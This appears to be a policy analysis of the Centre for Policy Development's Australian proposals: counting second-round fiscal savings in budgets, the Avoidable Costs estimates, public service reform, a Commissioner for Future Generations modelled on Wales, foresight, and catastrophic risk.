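Treasuries have good reasons for caution. People who propose programs want the forecast savings to be large, and the money has been spent before anyone can check them. In the invented example, halving the savings turns a ten-year gain into a loss. The 25-year costing still shows a gain, but only because it assumes the effect lasts more than two decades. A longer period captures more of the real benefit of prevention, but it also makes it easier for a program with a weaker forecast to show a gain.

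The savings may also never become money that a treasury can spend. If a program keeps a homeless man out of hospital, another patient will probably take the bed. The hospital treats more people for the same money, which is a real gain, but its budget does not fall. Carnegie UK's *Second Round Fiscal Effects* (2026), a discussion paper that makes a similar proposal for Britain, sensibly describes the saving as meeting the same share of demand at a lower cost. But the treasury can spend that saving elsewhere only if it gives the hospital less than it otherwise would have.

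Double counting is another risk. Estimates for a housing program and a mental health program might both include the same avoided hospital stay. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Including broader economic effects in policy costings* (2023) has a section on this problem. Fiscal estimates are also exposed to it whenever several programs serve the same people, although Carnegie UK treats it as a weakness of economic estimates in particular.

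British practice reflects these worries. The UK Treasury generally costs a measure by its direct effects. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, includes wider economic effects in its overall forecast but does not credit them to individual policies. In the United States, supporters of a bill can use estimates of faster growth to argue that it will pay for itself, and those estimates often cause political fights.

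CPD's safeguards address some of these problems. Leaving out economic growth removes the estimates that are easiest to inflate. Tracking each program would show which forecasts were wrong, and a central team that sees every bid could spot two programs claiming the same saving. For its evidence test, CPD asks for "a high degree of confidence", but its summary does not specify how many studies that takes or how much officials should discount results from small trials. Finance officials would have to decide, under pressure from ministers who want their programs funded.

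### Victoria and Porirua

Carnegie UK cites the Netherlands, Sweden, Canada and the United States as examples, but it mostly describes how they model the wider economy, which CPD wants to leave out. Victoria is a much better test. Its treasury introduced the Early Intervention Investment Framework in 2021, and Gaukroger wrote in 2024 that no other Australian jurisdiction counted second-round fiscal effects in formal costings.

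Victorian treasury officials estimate how much each program proposed under the framework will save by reducing demand for services. They count only savings they are highly confident of, reinvest the money in early intervention, and track whether the savings occur. Gaukroger reports that by September 2024 only one funded program had failed to deliver its projected savings.

Her main example is Journey to Social Inclusion, which supports people who are homeless. She writes that it cut homelessness by 90 per cent and hospital bed-stays by 60 per cent, and saved the state more than it cost. She does not say what the comparison was. People often enter such programs at their worst moment, and some would have improved anyway, so measuring the program's effect requires a similar group who did not get the help. The framework was also only three years old when she wrote, which is too short a time to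 test forecasts that run for decades.

Victoria has another advantage over the federal government. As a state, it pays for both homelessness services and hospitals, so it keeps much of what it saves. If the federal government paid for a similar program, the states would get a good part of the savings. Changing federal costing rules would not fix that. The two levels of government would need an agreement to share costs and savings, and Gaukroger's article doesn't propose one.

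The Porirua housing plan in New Zealand supports a different reform, putting a dollar value on wellbeing. The plan's benefits exceeded its cost only after analysts did this, so counting second-round fiscal effects alone would not have justified it. Warm, dry homes can be worth paying for even if they don't save the government money. If CPD relies too heavily on savings to argue for prevention, it may encourage treasuries to reject programs like this one.

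### What does late action cost?

In May 2025 CPD told officials that a report called *Avoidable Costs* was coming later that year. CPD has since published it. The Centre for Policy Development's *Avoidable Costs* estimates what governments spend each year on problems that earlier action might have prevented:

| Problem | Annual cost to Australian governments | What CPD counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
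| Child poverty | At least $16 billion | Child protection, health, legal, homelessness and education services; later support payments to adults who grew up poor |
| Potentially preventable disease | $18–29 billion | Hospital stays, Medicare, subsidised medicines and welfare payments |

CPD modelled both figures from available data and counted only direct costs to government, so they are much narrower than some other estimates. *Lasting impacts*, a consultancy report commissioned by the New South Wales Council of Social Service (NCOSS), puts the cost of child poverty at $60 billion a year in that state alone. About $34 billion of that is the value placed on poorer health and shorter lives, and the rest combines costs to governments with costs to the economy. CPD's choice is the right one for a budget argument, because the value placed on longer lives is not money a treasury would save.

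The estimates still don't measure what governments could save, because ending child poverty would cost money and much of the return would come after the children had grown up. If a policy removed a quarter of child poverty and costs fell in proportion, governments would eventually save about $4 billion a year, before paying for the policy. Costs might well fall by less, because poor families often face other problems that extra income does not solve. Adding the two rows together would count some spending twice, because both include health care and welfare payments.

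A third case study concerns more than 160,000 sites contaminated by substances such as asbestos, lead and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. CPD thinks the cost makes governments unlikely to clean up most of them. If they don't, much of the harm is to people's health and from land they cannot use, and it never appears in a budget.

CPD proposes an Avoidable Costs Unit in the federal Treasury and in each state and territory treasury. In an extract in Government News' *Avoidable costs in government*, CPD compares the unit to the team that runs Victoria's framework. The unit's staff would help departments estimate avoidable costs and could later check whether the savings were achieved. CPD notes that the Australian Centre for Evaluation already has some of the necessary skills. This may be the most practical idea in CPD's budget work, because the unit could start before Cabinet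 changed any costing rule, and its records would show whether a change was safe.

### Reorganising the public service

Costing rules are one of many things CPD would change. For its 2025 paper *Embedding Progress*, CPD interviewed public servants who had worked on reforms in Australia and overseas. The paper's overview does not give the number of interviews or explain how CPD chose the interviewees. Officials who ran a reform that stalled know a lot about why, but they may be inclined to blame limits on what they were allowed to do.

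CPD drew six principles from this work. Governments should know what they are working towards, act across departments, attend to the people who make decisions, look beyond numbers, design tools that are easy to use, and pay for proper execution. The advice to look beyond numbers is slightly at odds with CPD's budget proposals, which would require officials to estimate much more than they do now.

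The 13 recommendations fall into three groups:

| Group | Recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Vision | 1. Set wellbeing goals for the whole government. 2. Write them into the remits of ministers and departments. 3. Align departments' shorter-term objectives with them. |
| People and culture | 4. Build scrutiny and accountability around the goals. 5. Develop shared ways of working. 6. Seek ideas from more people, including junior staff. |
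| Resources and infrastructure | 7. Map government activity. 8. Assess how government allocates all its resources, not just changes in spending. 9. Count second-round fiscal effects. 10. Require a single impact analysis for each proposal. 11. Establish an Institute for Fiscal Practice. 12. Record missing data and evidence. 13. Evaluate larger proposals after they begin. |

The second recommendation would change ministers' jobs the most. A housing minister might share responsibility for a health goal, and CPD wants governments to judge and reward senior officials on their ability to work towards such goals. This gives ministers and officials a reason to cooperate, but it also makes it easier to blame others for failure, since no single minister controls the result. CPD recognises this problem, and the discussion list for its May 2025 roundtable included the "tension between collaboration and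 single point of accountability". Good work is also hard to reward because, as CPD told Treasury, wellbeing indicators move slowly. An official could do excellent work for five years without the indicators improving.

With a map of government activity, an official designing a youth program could see which other departments already spend money on the same young people, and where a new program would duplicate or undercut their work. The map would also help officials avoid double counting by showing where they might credit the same savings to more than one program.

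CPD's proposed single impact analysis would build on an existing system. The budget rules already require an impact analysis with every proposal, as well as a gender analysis and an account of effects on First Nations people. The Office of Impact Analysis, a branch of the Prime Minister's department, decides which proposals need the full version. It made about 3,800 preliminary assessments in the two years to June 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office. CPD would require one overarching analysis that directly addresses the government's goals. This could replace the separate statements, but if departments keep the old forms too, it will add to their paperwork.

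The case for compulsory evaluation is the clearest. The rules require departments only to show that they will plan an evaluation. CEDA (2023), an economic research body, found that 95 per cent of federal programs over the previous decade had not been properly evaluated. Without evaluations, officials could not meet CPD's evidence test for savings. The Institute for Fiscal Practice is harder to assess because the list CPD gave officials names it without describing its duties.

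### Must governments adopt all 13?

CPD warns in *Effectiveness, not just efficiency, should be focus of next government* that transformational change will not happen unless governments implement every recommendation in this package. In its briefing for the May 2025 roundtable, it tells officials that they can plan and sequence the changes but "can't pick and choose".

The briefing uses the National Agreement on Closing the Gap as its case study. Australian governments made the agreement with the Coalition of Peaks, which represents Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander community-controlled organisations, to improve outcomes for First Nations people. It has clear targets and four "Priority Reforms": shared decision-making, a stronger community-controlled sector, changes inside government organisations, and shared regional data. In 2024 the Productivity Commission found very poor progress.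 The Centre for Policy Development says this is largely because governments have not carried out the Priority Reforms, and concludes that goals fail when the culture of government does not change.

That is a fair reading, and a useful warning to anyone who thinks national wellbeing goals would be enough. But it does not show that governments need all 13 recommendations. Governments agreed to the reforms but did not implement them properly, so the case is little evidence of what happens when a government fully implements some reforms and omits others.

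Victoria did roughly that when it adopted a version of recommendation nine, and CPD cites the result as a success. CPD could reply that a better way to fund early intervention is an improvement, not a transformation. But if only the complete package counts as transformation, the claim is very hard to test, because CPD can blame any disappointing reform on whichever part was missing. In practice, CPD is more flexible than its slogan. It published the costing change and the Avoidable Costs Unit as separate proposals, and gave the roundtable a list of things governments could do now.

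New Zealand is a harder case for CPD. In 2022 Gaukroger and Trebeck presented it as an example for Australia because ministers' budget bids had to address five wellbeing goals. The country had also written wellbeing into its budget law. The Labour government of 2017 to 2023 produced these wellbeing budgets, and by September 2026 Tukaki was asking in *Beyond the Bottom Line* what New Zealand had lost when wellbeing disappeared from the budget. CPD can point out that New Zealand never adopted the full package of 13 reforms, but a new government that does not want a wellbeing budget could probably discard those too.

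Andrew Hudson, CPD's chief executive, says the reforms "will not be implemented in one or two terms of government". New Zealand's Labour government had two terms. If the reforms work only as a complete set that takes more than two terms to build, voters may well replace the government before the reforms produce anything worth defending. That is a strong practical reason to begin with parts that work on their own, such as evaluation and tracking savings.

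## How does CPD approach future generations, foresight and catastrophic risk?

New Zealand stopped producing wellbeing budgets even though it had written wellbeing into its budget law. Campaigners for future generations want stronger protection, through a duty on the whole of government to consider people not yet born and an independent commissioner to hold it to that duty. CPD has supported this campaign in Australia, but other groups have led it.

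### Who did what in the campaign

Sophie Howe, the former Welsh commissioner, toured Australia for two weeks in 2023. CPD hosted the visit with Susan Harris Rimmer, a human rights lawyer at Griffith University who founded EveryGen, a group of policy experts working on fairness between generations. According to Griffith University, EveryGen sponsored the visit, and Howe met politicians, officials and community groups in Brisbane, Sydney and Canberra. Howe also gave that year's Menadue Oration, CPD's flagship event.

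EveryGen wanted political parties to promise a Future Generations Act at the next election. Its researchers had compared how different countries protect future people, and preferred the Welsh model because it might change how public servants work. In UTS's *The rights of future generations*, a recorded discussion with Howe, Harris Rimmer gave this as the reason for the partnership with CPD.

Foundations for Tomorrow, a youth-led non-profit, did the most to bring a bill to Parliament. It ran the For Our Future campaign, and the independent MP Sophie Scamps consulted it closely on the bill. Eastsider News' *Environmental policy* (2025) reports that the Intergenerational Fairness Coalition also backed the bill. CPD belongs to that coalition and takes credit, "together with a coalition", for advocating the national conversation that the bill included.

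### What a commissioner can and cannot compel

Howe described the Welsh commissioner's job as "both coach and referee". The commissioner advises public bodies, commissions research, brings people together and monitors progress towards the seven goals in the Welsh Act, but "can't force anyone to do anything or stop anyone doing anything".

The commissioner's strongest power is a review under section 20 of the Act. A public body has to take part, supply evidence and respond to the commissioner's recommendations. If it rejects one, it must publish its reasons and say what it will do instead. Howe used her last review to examine how the Welsh Government applied the Act. The review led to a joint improvement plan and a "maturity matrix", which describes stages of progress. On prevention, for example, a department at the lowest stage treats each problem in isolation, while one at the highest has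 a clear plan to tackle root causes.

Commissioners have seldom used this power. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, records two section 20 reviews in the Act's first decade, both by Howe. Her successor, Derek Walker, has since opened a page for a 2026 review called Project Ynni. Reviews cost extra money, and a change in accounting rules stopped Walker from saving up for them. Howe told the committee that the threat of a review was sometimes enough to produce action.

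### The M4 relief road

The best-known test of the office was a plan to relieve congestion near Newport with 13 miles of new motorway. Howe says the plan would have used up the Welsh Government's entire borrowing capacity. Supporters said the road was essential for prosperity, but Howe replied that it did not fit the Act's low-carbon definition of prosperity. She also asked how a road through a nature reserve would serve the goal of a resilient Wales, and how it would make Wales more equal when a quarter of the lowest-income families had no car.

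The inspector at a public inquiry still recommended the road, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in June 2019. CIHT's *Newport relief road scrapped by Welsh Government* quotes two reasons from the decision letter: the Welsh Cabinet had decided in April that the cost was unacceptable, and Drakeford gave "greater weight than the inspector did" to environmental harm. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) adds that Drakeford was especially concerned about protected sites on the Gwent Levels.

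Howe presents the cancellation as a result of her public dispute with the Government. The letter makes that plausible but doesn't establish it, because the Cabinet's refusal to pay would have stopped the road even if Drakeford had agreed with the inspector about the environment. Howe and the Government had also disagreed about what the Act required. Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*, reported that Howe arranged a meeting after the decision to discuss "fundamental differences" in how they read it. Her influence is clearer in what followed. Drakeford set up a commission to find other answers to the congestion, and Howe says the seven goals shaped its terms of reference.

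The argument has since reopened. On 6 October 2026 Welsh ministers announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport (Mansfield 2026, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*). That morning Walker had urged them not to "take Wales backwards" (Price 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). The Plaid Cymru government has ruled out the original route, but Labour, whose government cancelled it, now supports an amended version (Black 2026, *A U-turn too far*). A commissioner can make it politically harder for one government to build a road, but cannot bind the next government.

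### Criticism of the Welsh record

The Senedd committee found good work in some places but little system-wide change. Walker told it that Wales was "not on track" to achieve the seven goals, though public bodies were getting better at applying the Act. The campaign group Climate Cymru said organisations often treat the Act as a box to tick. Few of the nearly 350 members of the public who took part in the committee's engagement work knew much about the Act. They liked its aims once someone explained them, but many felt public bodies still ignored their views.

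Limited funding is part of the explanation. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the commissioner's office gets £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. That budget pays for a few dozen staff at most, who have to keep track of decisions by every Welsh health board, council and national agency.

### The Australian bill

Scamps introduced the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill on 10 February 2025, and Liberal MP Bridget Archer seconded it. In *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill 2025*, Scamps gives the bill four aims: a legal framework for fairness between generations, a duty on government and public bodies, an independent Commissioner for Future Generations, and a national conversation led by the commissioner.

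How much the duty demands depends on its wording. Scamps describes it as a duty to "take into account" the long-term effects of decisions, which a minister could meet by reading a paragraph about future people and then approving the project anyway. The summary in the Parliament of Australia's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill 2025* (2025) describes a more demanding duty, under which public bodies must "act in pursuit of" the wellbeing of current and future generations. A court could check fairly easily whether a minister had considered something, but would find it much harder to decide whether a tax cut or a new airport pursued the wellbeing of people born in 2080.

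The national conversation is the part of Scamps's plan closest to CPD's own proposals. In Wales, the conversation produced the goals that legislators then wrote into the Act. Scamps would have the commissioner run it, so members of Parliament would have to vote on the law before hearing what the public wanted. That order would at least give the conversation a budget and someone responsible for it, which Treasury's postponed version never had.

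The House of Representatives never voted on the bill. It lapsed on 28 March 2025, when Parliament dissolved for the election, less than seven weeks after Scamps introduced it. By early December 2026, she had reintroduced another of her bills, on political appointments to public boards, but apparently not this one.

### Does the public want a commissioner?

Campaigners cite a survey in which 97 per cent of Australians said policies should consider the interests of future generations, and 81 per cent said politicians think too much about the short term. Scamps credits the survey to EveryGen. *For our future*, a policy brief by Furlong, Goytizolo and colleagues that argues for an Act, adds that 79 per cent supported a Commissioner for Future Generations "or a similar body".

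The main problem with the 97 per cent figure is that almost nobody would say government should ignore future people. Someone who wants to close every coal mine and someone who wants to cut public debt could both be among the 97 per cent, each for the sake of their grandchildren. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since the survey had 1,000 respondents.

The 79 per cent figure is more informative because it is about an institution, but "a similar body" could mean anything from a parliamentary committee to a regulator with a veto. A better survey would describe the job and name a drawback, for example by asking whether people would still want a commissioner who could delay a popular hospital or road for six months. CPD's polling gives some reason to expect lower support on that question, since few respondents in either the oldest or the youngest group chose opportunities for future generations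 as government's main purpose.

### Objections to a commissioner

Some critics worry about giving an unelected official power over elected ministers. Israel once had a Commissioner for Future Generations who could delay legislation. Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, researchers who gave evidence to the Senedd committee, said this power led to the post being abolished after a single term. The Welsh commissioner has no veto, which largely answers the democratic objection but is also why people complain that the office is too weak. Australian campaigners cannot fully satisfy both groups of critics. Letting Parliament appoint and fund the commissioner, as the committee recommended for Wales, would at least make the office more independent of ministers.

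The Welsh duties are also hard to enforce in court. Several organisations told the committee that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision, and Food Sense Wales pointed to failed attempts to stop fast food outlets. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, said the absence of enforceable rights was an "intentional policy choice". The legal scholar Caer Smyth thought courts could review some of the procedural duties, such as taking account of the five ways of working. A claimant who won such a case might force a council to reconsider, but the council could then make the same decision and document it better.

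Several public bodies defended the present approach, fearing that stricter enforcement would make officials focus on compliance and become less willing to cooperate. Howe suggested letting the commissioner go to court when a body fails to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review. The committee went further and recommended considering a power to bring cases against decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals. Howe's version seems better for Australia to try first, because a judge could decide whether a department had answered a recommendation without deciding what future generations need.

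A commissioner may also duplicate the work of other offices. In Wales, both the commissioner and the Auditor General assess how public bodies apply the Act. They have agreed to divide the work, but the Auditor General told the committee that nobody starting from "a blank sheet of paper" would design the duties this way. Local councils also complain about paperwork, and the Vale of Glamorgan Council said that preparing an assessment and a plan takes up nearly half of each five-year cycle.

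Australia already has an Auditor-General, a Productivity Commission and a Centre for Evaluation. The case for adding a commissioner is that someone should challenge large decisions before governments commit to them, as Howe did with the M4. An Australian law could give the commissioner that role and leave auditing to the Auditor-General.

### What CPD proposes on foresight

Foresight is the structured study of possible futures, which officials use to test present policy. CPD's clearest proposal is in *A framework for performance reporting and driving wellbeing outcomes in NSW* (2024), its submission to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry. The submission suggests dedicated units to train public servants in two skills and support them with research. "Upstream thinking" means looking for the root causes of a problem, and "futures thinking" means asking at the start of a policy what success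 would look like over "the next decade or longer". CPD notes that an office in the Prime Minister's department already does this type of work.

CPD describes futures thinking as covering only part of foresight. Suppose officials are planning a new hospital on the coast. They might start by picturing shorter waiting times and healthier patients in 2040, then work out which services would produce them. They would also need to ask how the hospital would cope with a flood that cuts the access road, a long heatwave or a pandemic, because a plan that leads to the desired future could still fail in most undesired ones.

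Wales requires its government to publish a report on future trends, which other public bodies can use in their planning. The nearest Australian equivalent is Treasury's Intergenerational Report, which projects the population, the economy and the budget over 40 years. Furlong and colleagues count it among the foundations Australia could build a future generations policy on. The report is useful for anticipating slow pressures such as ageing, but a projection of current trends can't show how a policy would perform if those trends did not continue.

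### Climate as a present duty

CPD's most concrete work on long-term risk is on climate change. It commissioned a legal opinion on company directors' duties regarding climate risks, and has also published reports on public authorities and the Future Fund, the federal government's investment fund.

Directors must act with reasonable care. If a sensible director could foresee that floods or new carbon rules will damage the company, a director who ignores that risk may breach this duty now, even if the loss comes 20 years later. This approach does not require giving future people new legal rights or appointing a commissioner.

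But directors owe this duty to their company. A mining firm could protect its own sites from floods, plan for carbon rules and still sell coal whose emissions harm everyone else. The approach works best when the decision-maker will bear the loss, as an investment fund does when its assets lose value. For a public authority, much depends on what its founding law requires it to consider.

The Sharma case shows how hard it is to extend such a duty to ministers. Eight young Australians argued that the federal environment minister had to consider the future harm from carbon emissions when deciding whether to approve a larger coal mine. A judge agreed with them in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision in March 2022. At the UTS event, the law professor Michael Thomson said many people think other climate cases could still succeed. For now, CPD's approach through company law looks more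 secure than a general ministerial duty to young people.

### Catastrophic risk

CPD does not appear to have published any work on catastrophic risk as a class, meaning events such as severe pandemics or nuclear war that do far more harm than ordinary disasters. Its May 2025 briefing for officials listed new technologies, including artificial intelligence, and threats to national security among the trends that make government more complex. CPD said that such trends would require "new and still undefined regulatory frameworks", but did not propose any.

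Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian charity that works on threats to humanity's long-term future, starts from these events. In a submission on disaster management, it estimates each hazard's expected harm by multiplying the chance of an event in a given year by the number of deaths it would cause. A 5 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths and a 50 per cent chance of 100 deaths both come to 50 expected deaths a year.

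| Hazard | Expected deaths a year in Australia |
| --- | --- |
| Cyclones | 4.3 |
| Bushfires | 7.5 |
| Floods | 16 |
| Heatwaves | 20 |
| Famine after a huge volcanic eruption | 42 |
| Pandemics | 190 |
| Nuclear war | 7,000 to 156,000 |

Good Ancestors calls this "the crudest possible sketch". The range for nuclear war, for example, comes from two very different sets of assumptions. The higher figure assumes that there is a 1 per cent chance of war each year and that Australians would die at the same rate as everyone else. The lower figure assumes an annual chance of about 0.1 per cent and allows for Australia's distance from the likely targets. Neither probability is based on a record of past nuclear wars, so a reader could reasonably distrust both.

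The argument doesn't depend on them. The estimate for pandemics alone is about four times the total for cyclones, bushfires, floods and heatwaves, and it is based on two actual events, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. Yet Good Ancestors found that about half the money in the first round of the federal Disaster Ready Fund went to bushfires, and that no grant was aimed at a catastrophic hazard.

CPD and Good Ancestors both blame short-term thinking and want public servants to counter it. But CPD's budget proposals suit problems that occur every year, such as child poverty and preventable disease, because officials can follow the people a program helps and count the savings, which they cannot do for rare disasters.

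Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion. A program that costs $20 million a year would cut the damage by a tenth. Its expected saving is $100 million a year, five times its cost. But the disaster has about a 90 per cent chance of not happening in the next ten years, and anyone tracking the savings would then record none. Officials could hardly predict this saving with the "high degree of confidence" that CPD's costing rule requires, so the rule would probably exclude the program.

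### Could a wellbeing dashboard detect these risks?

Most indicators describe what has already happened to an average person or to a share of the population, so a risk can rise sharply without changing any of them. Two countries could have the same health, incomes and life satisfaction while one faces a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year and the other a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, there is still about an 80 per cent chance that neither has had a catastrophe, and their indicators would look the same. The indicators would change only after a catastrophe, too late to help prevent it.

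Averaging over more years doesn't solve the problem. Good Ancestors points out that three fires caused a substantial portion of all Australian bushfire deaths. An average over a decade without such a fire would make the danger look small, and one such fire could then make it look enormous, even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Measuring What Matters tracks whether people feel safe when they consider world events. The recent fall in that figure may reflect real dangers, but it measures worry, which can rise because of the news while the risk stays the same, or stay low because people haven't heard about a new risk.

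A government could instead track its preparations: how many extra patients hospitals could treat in an emergency, how long food and medicine would last if imports stopped, and how many major hazards have a tested plan and a responsible minister. It could also publish experts' estimates of how likely each catastrophe is, with the range of disagreement. CPD's request for placeholders supports this, and catastrophic risk is a strong candidate for one. CPD told New South Wales that without placeholders, the data a government already collects may determine its priorities.
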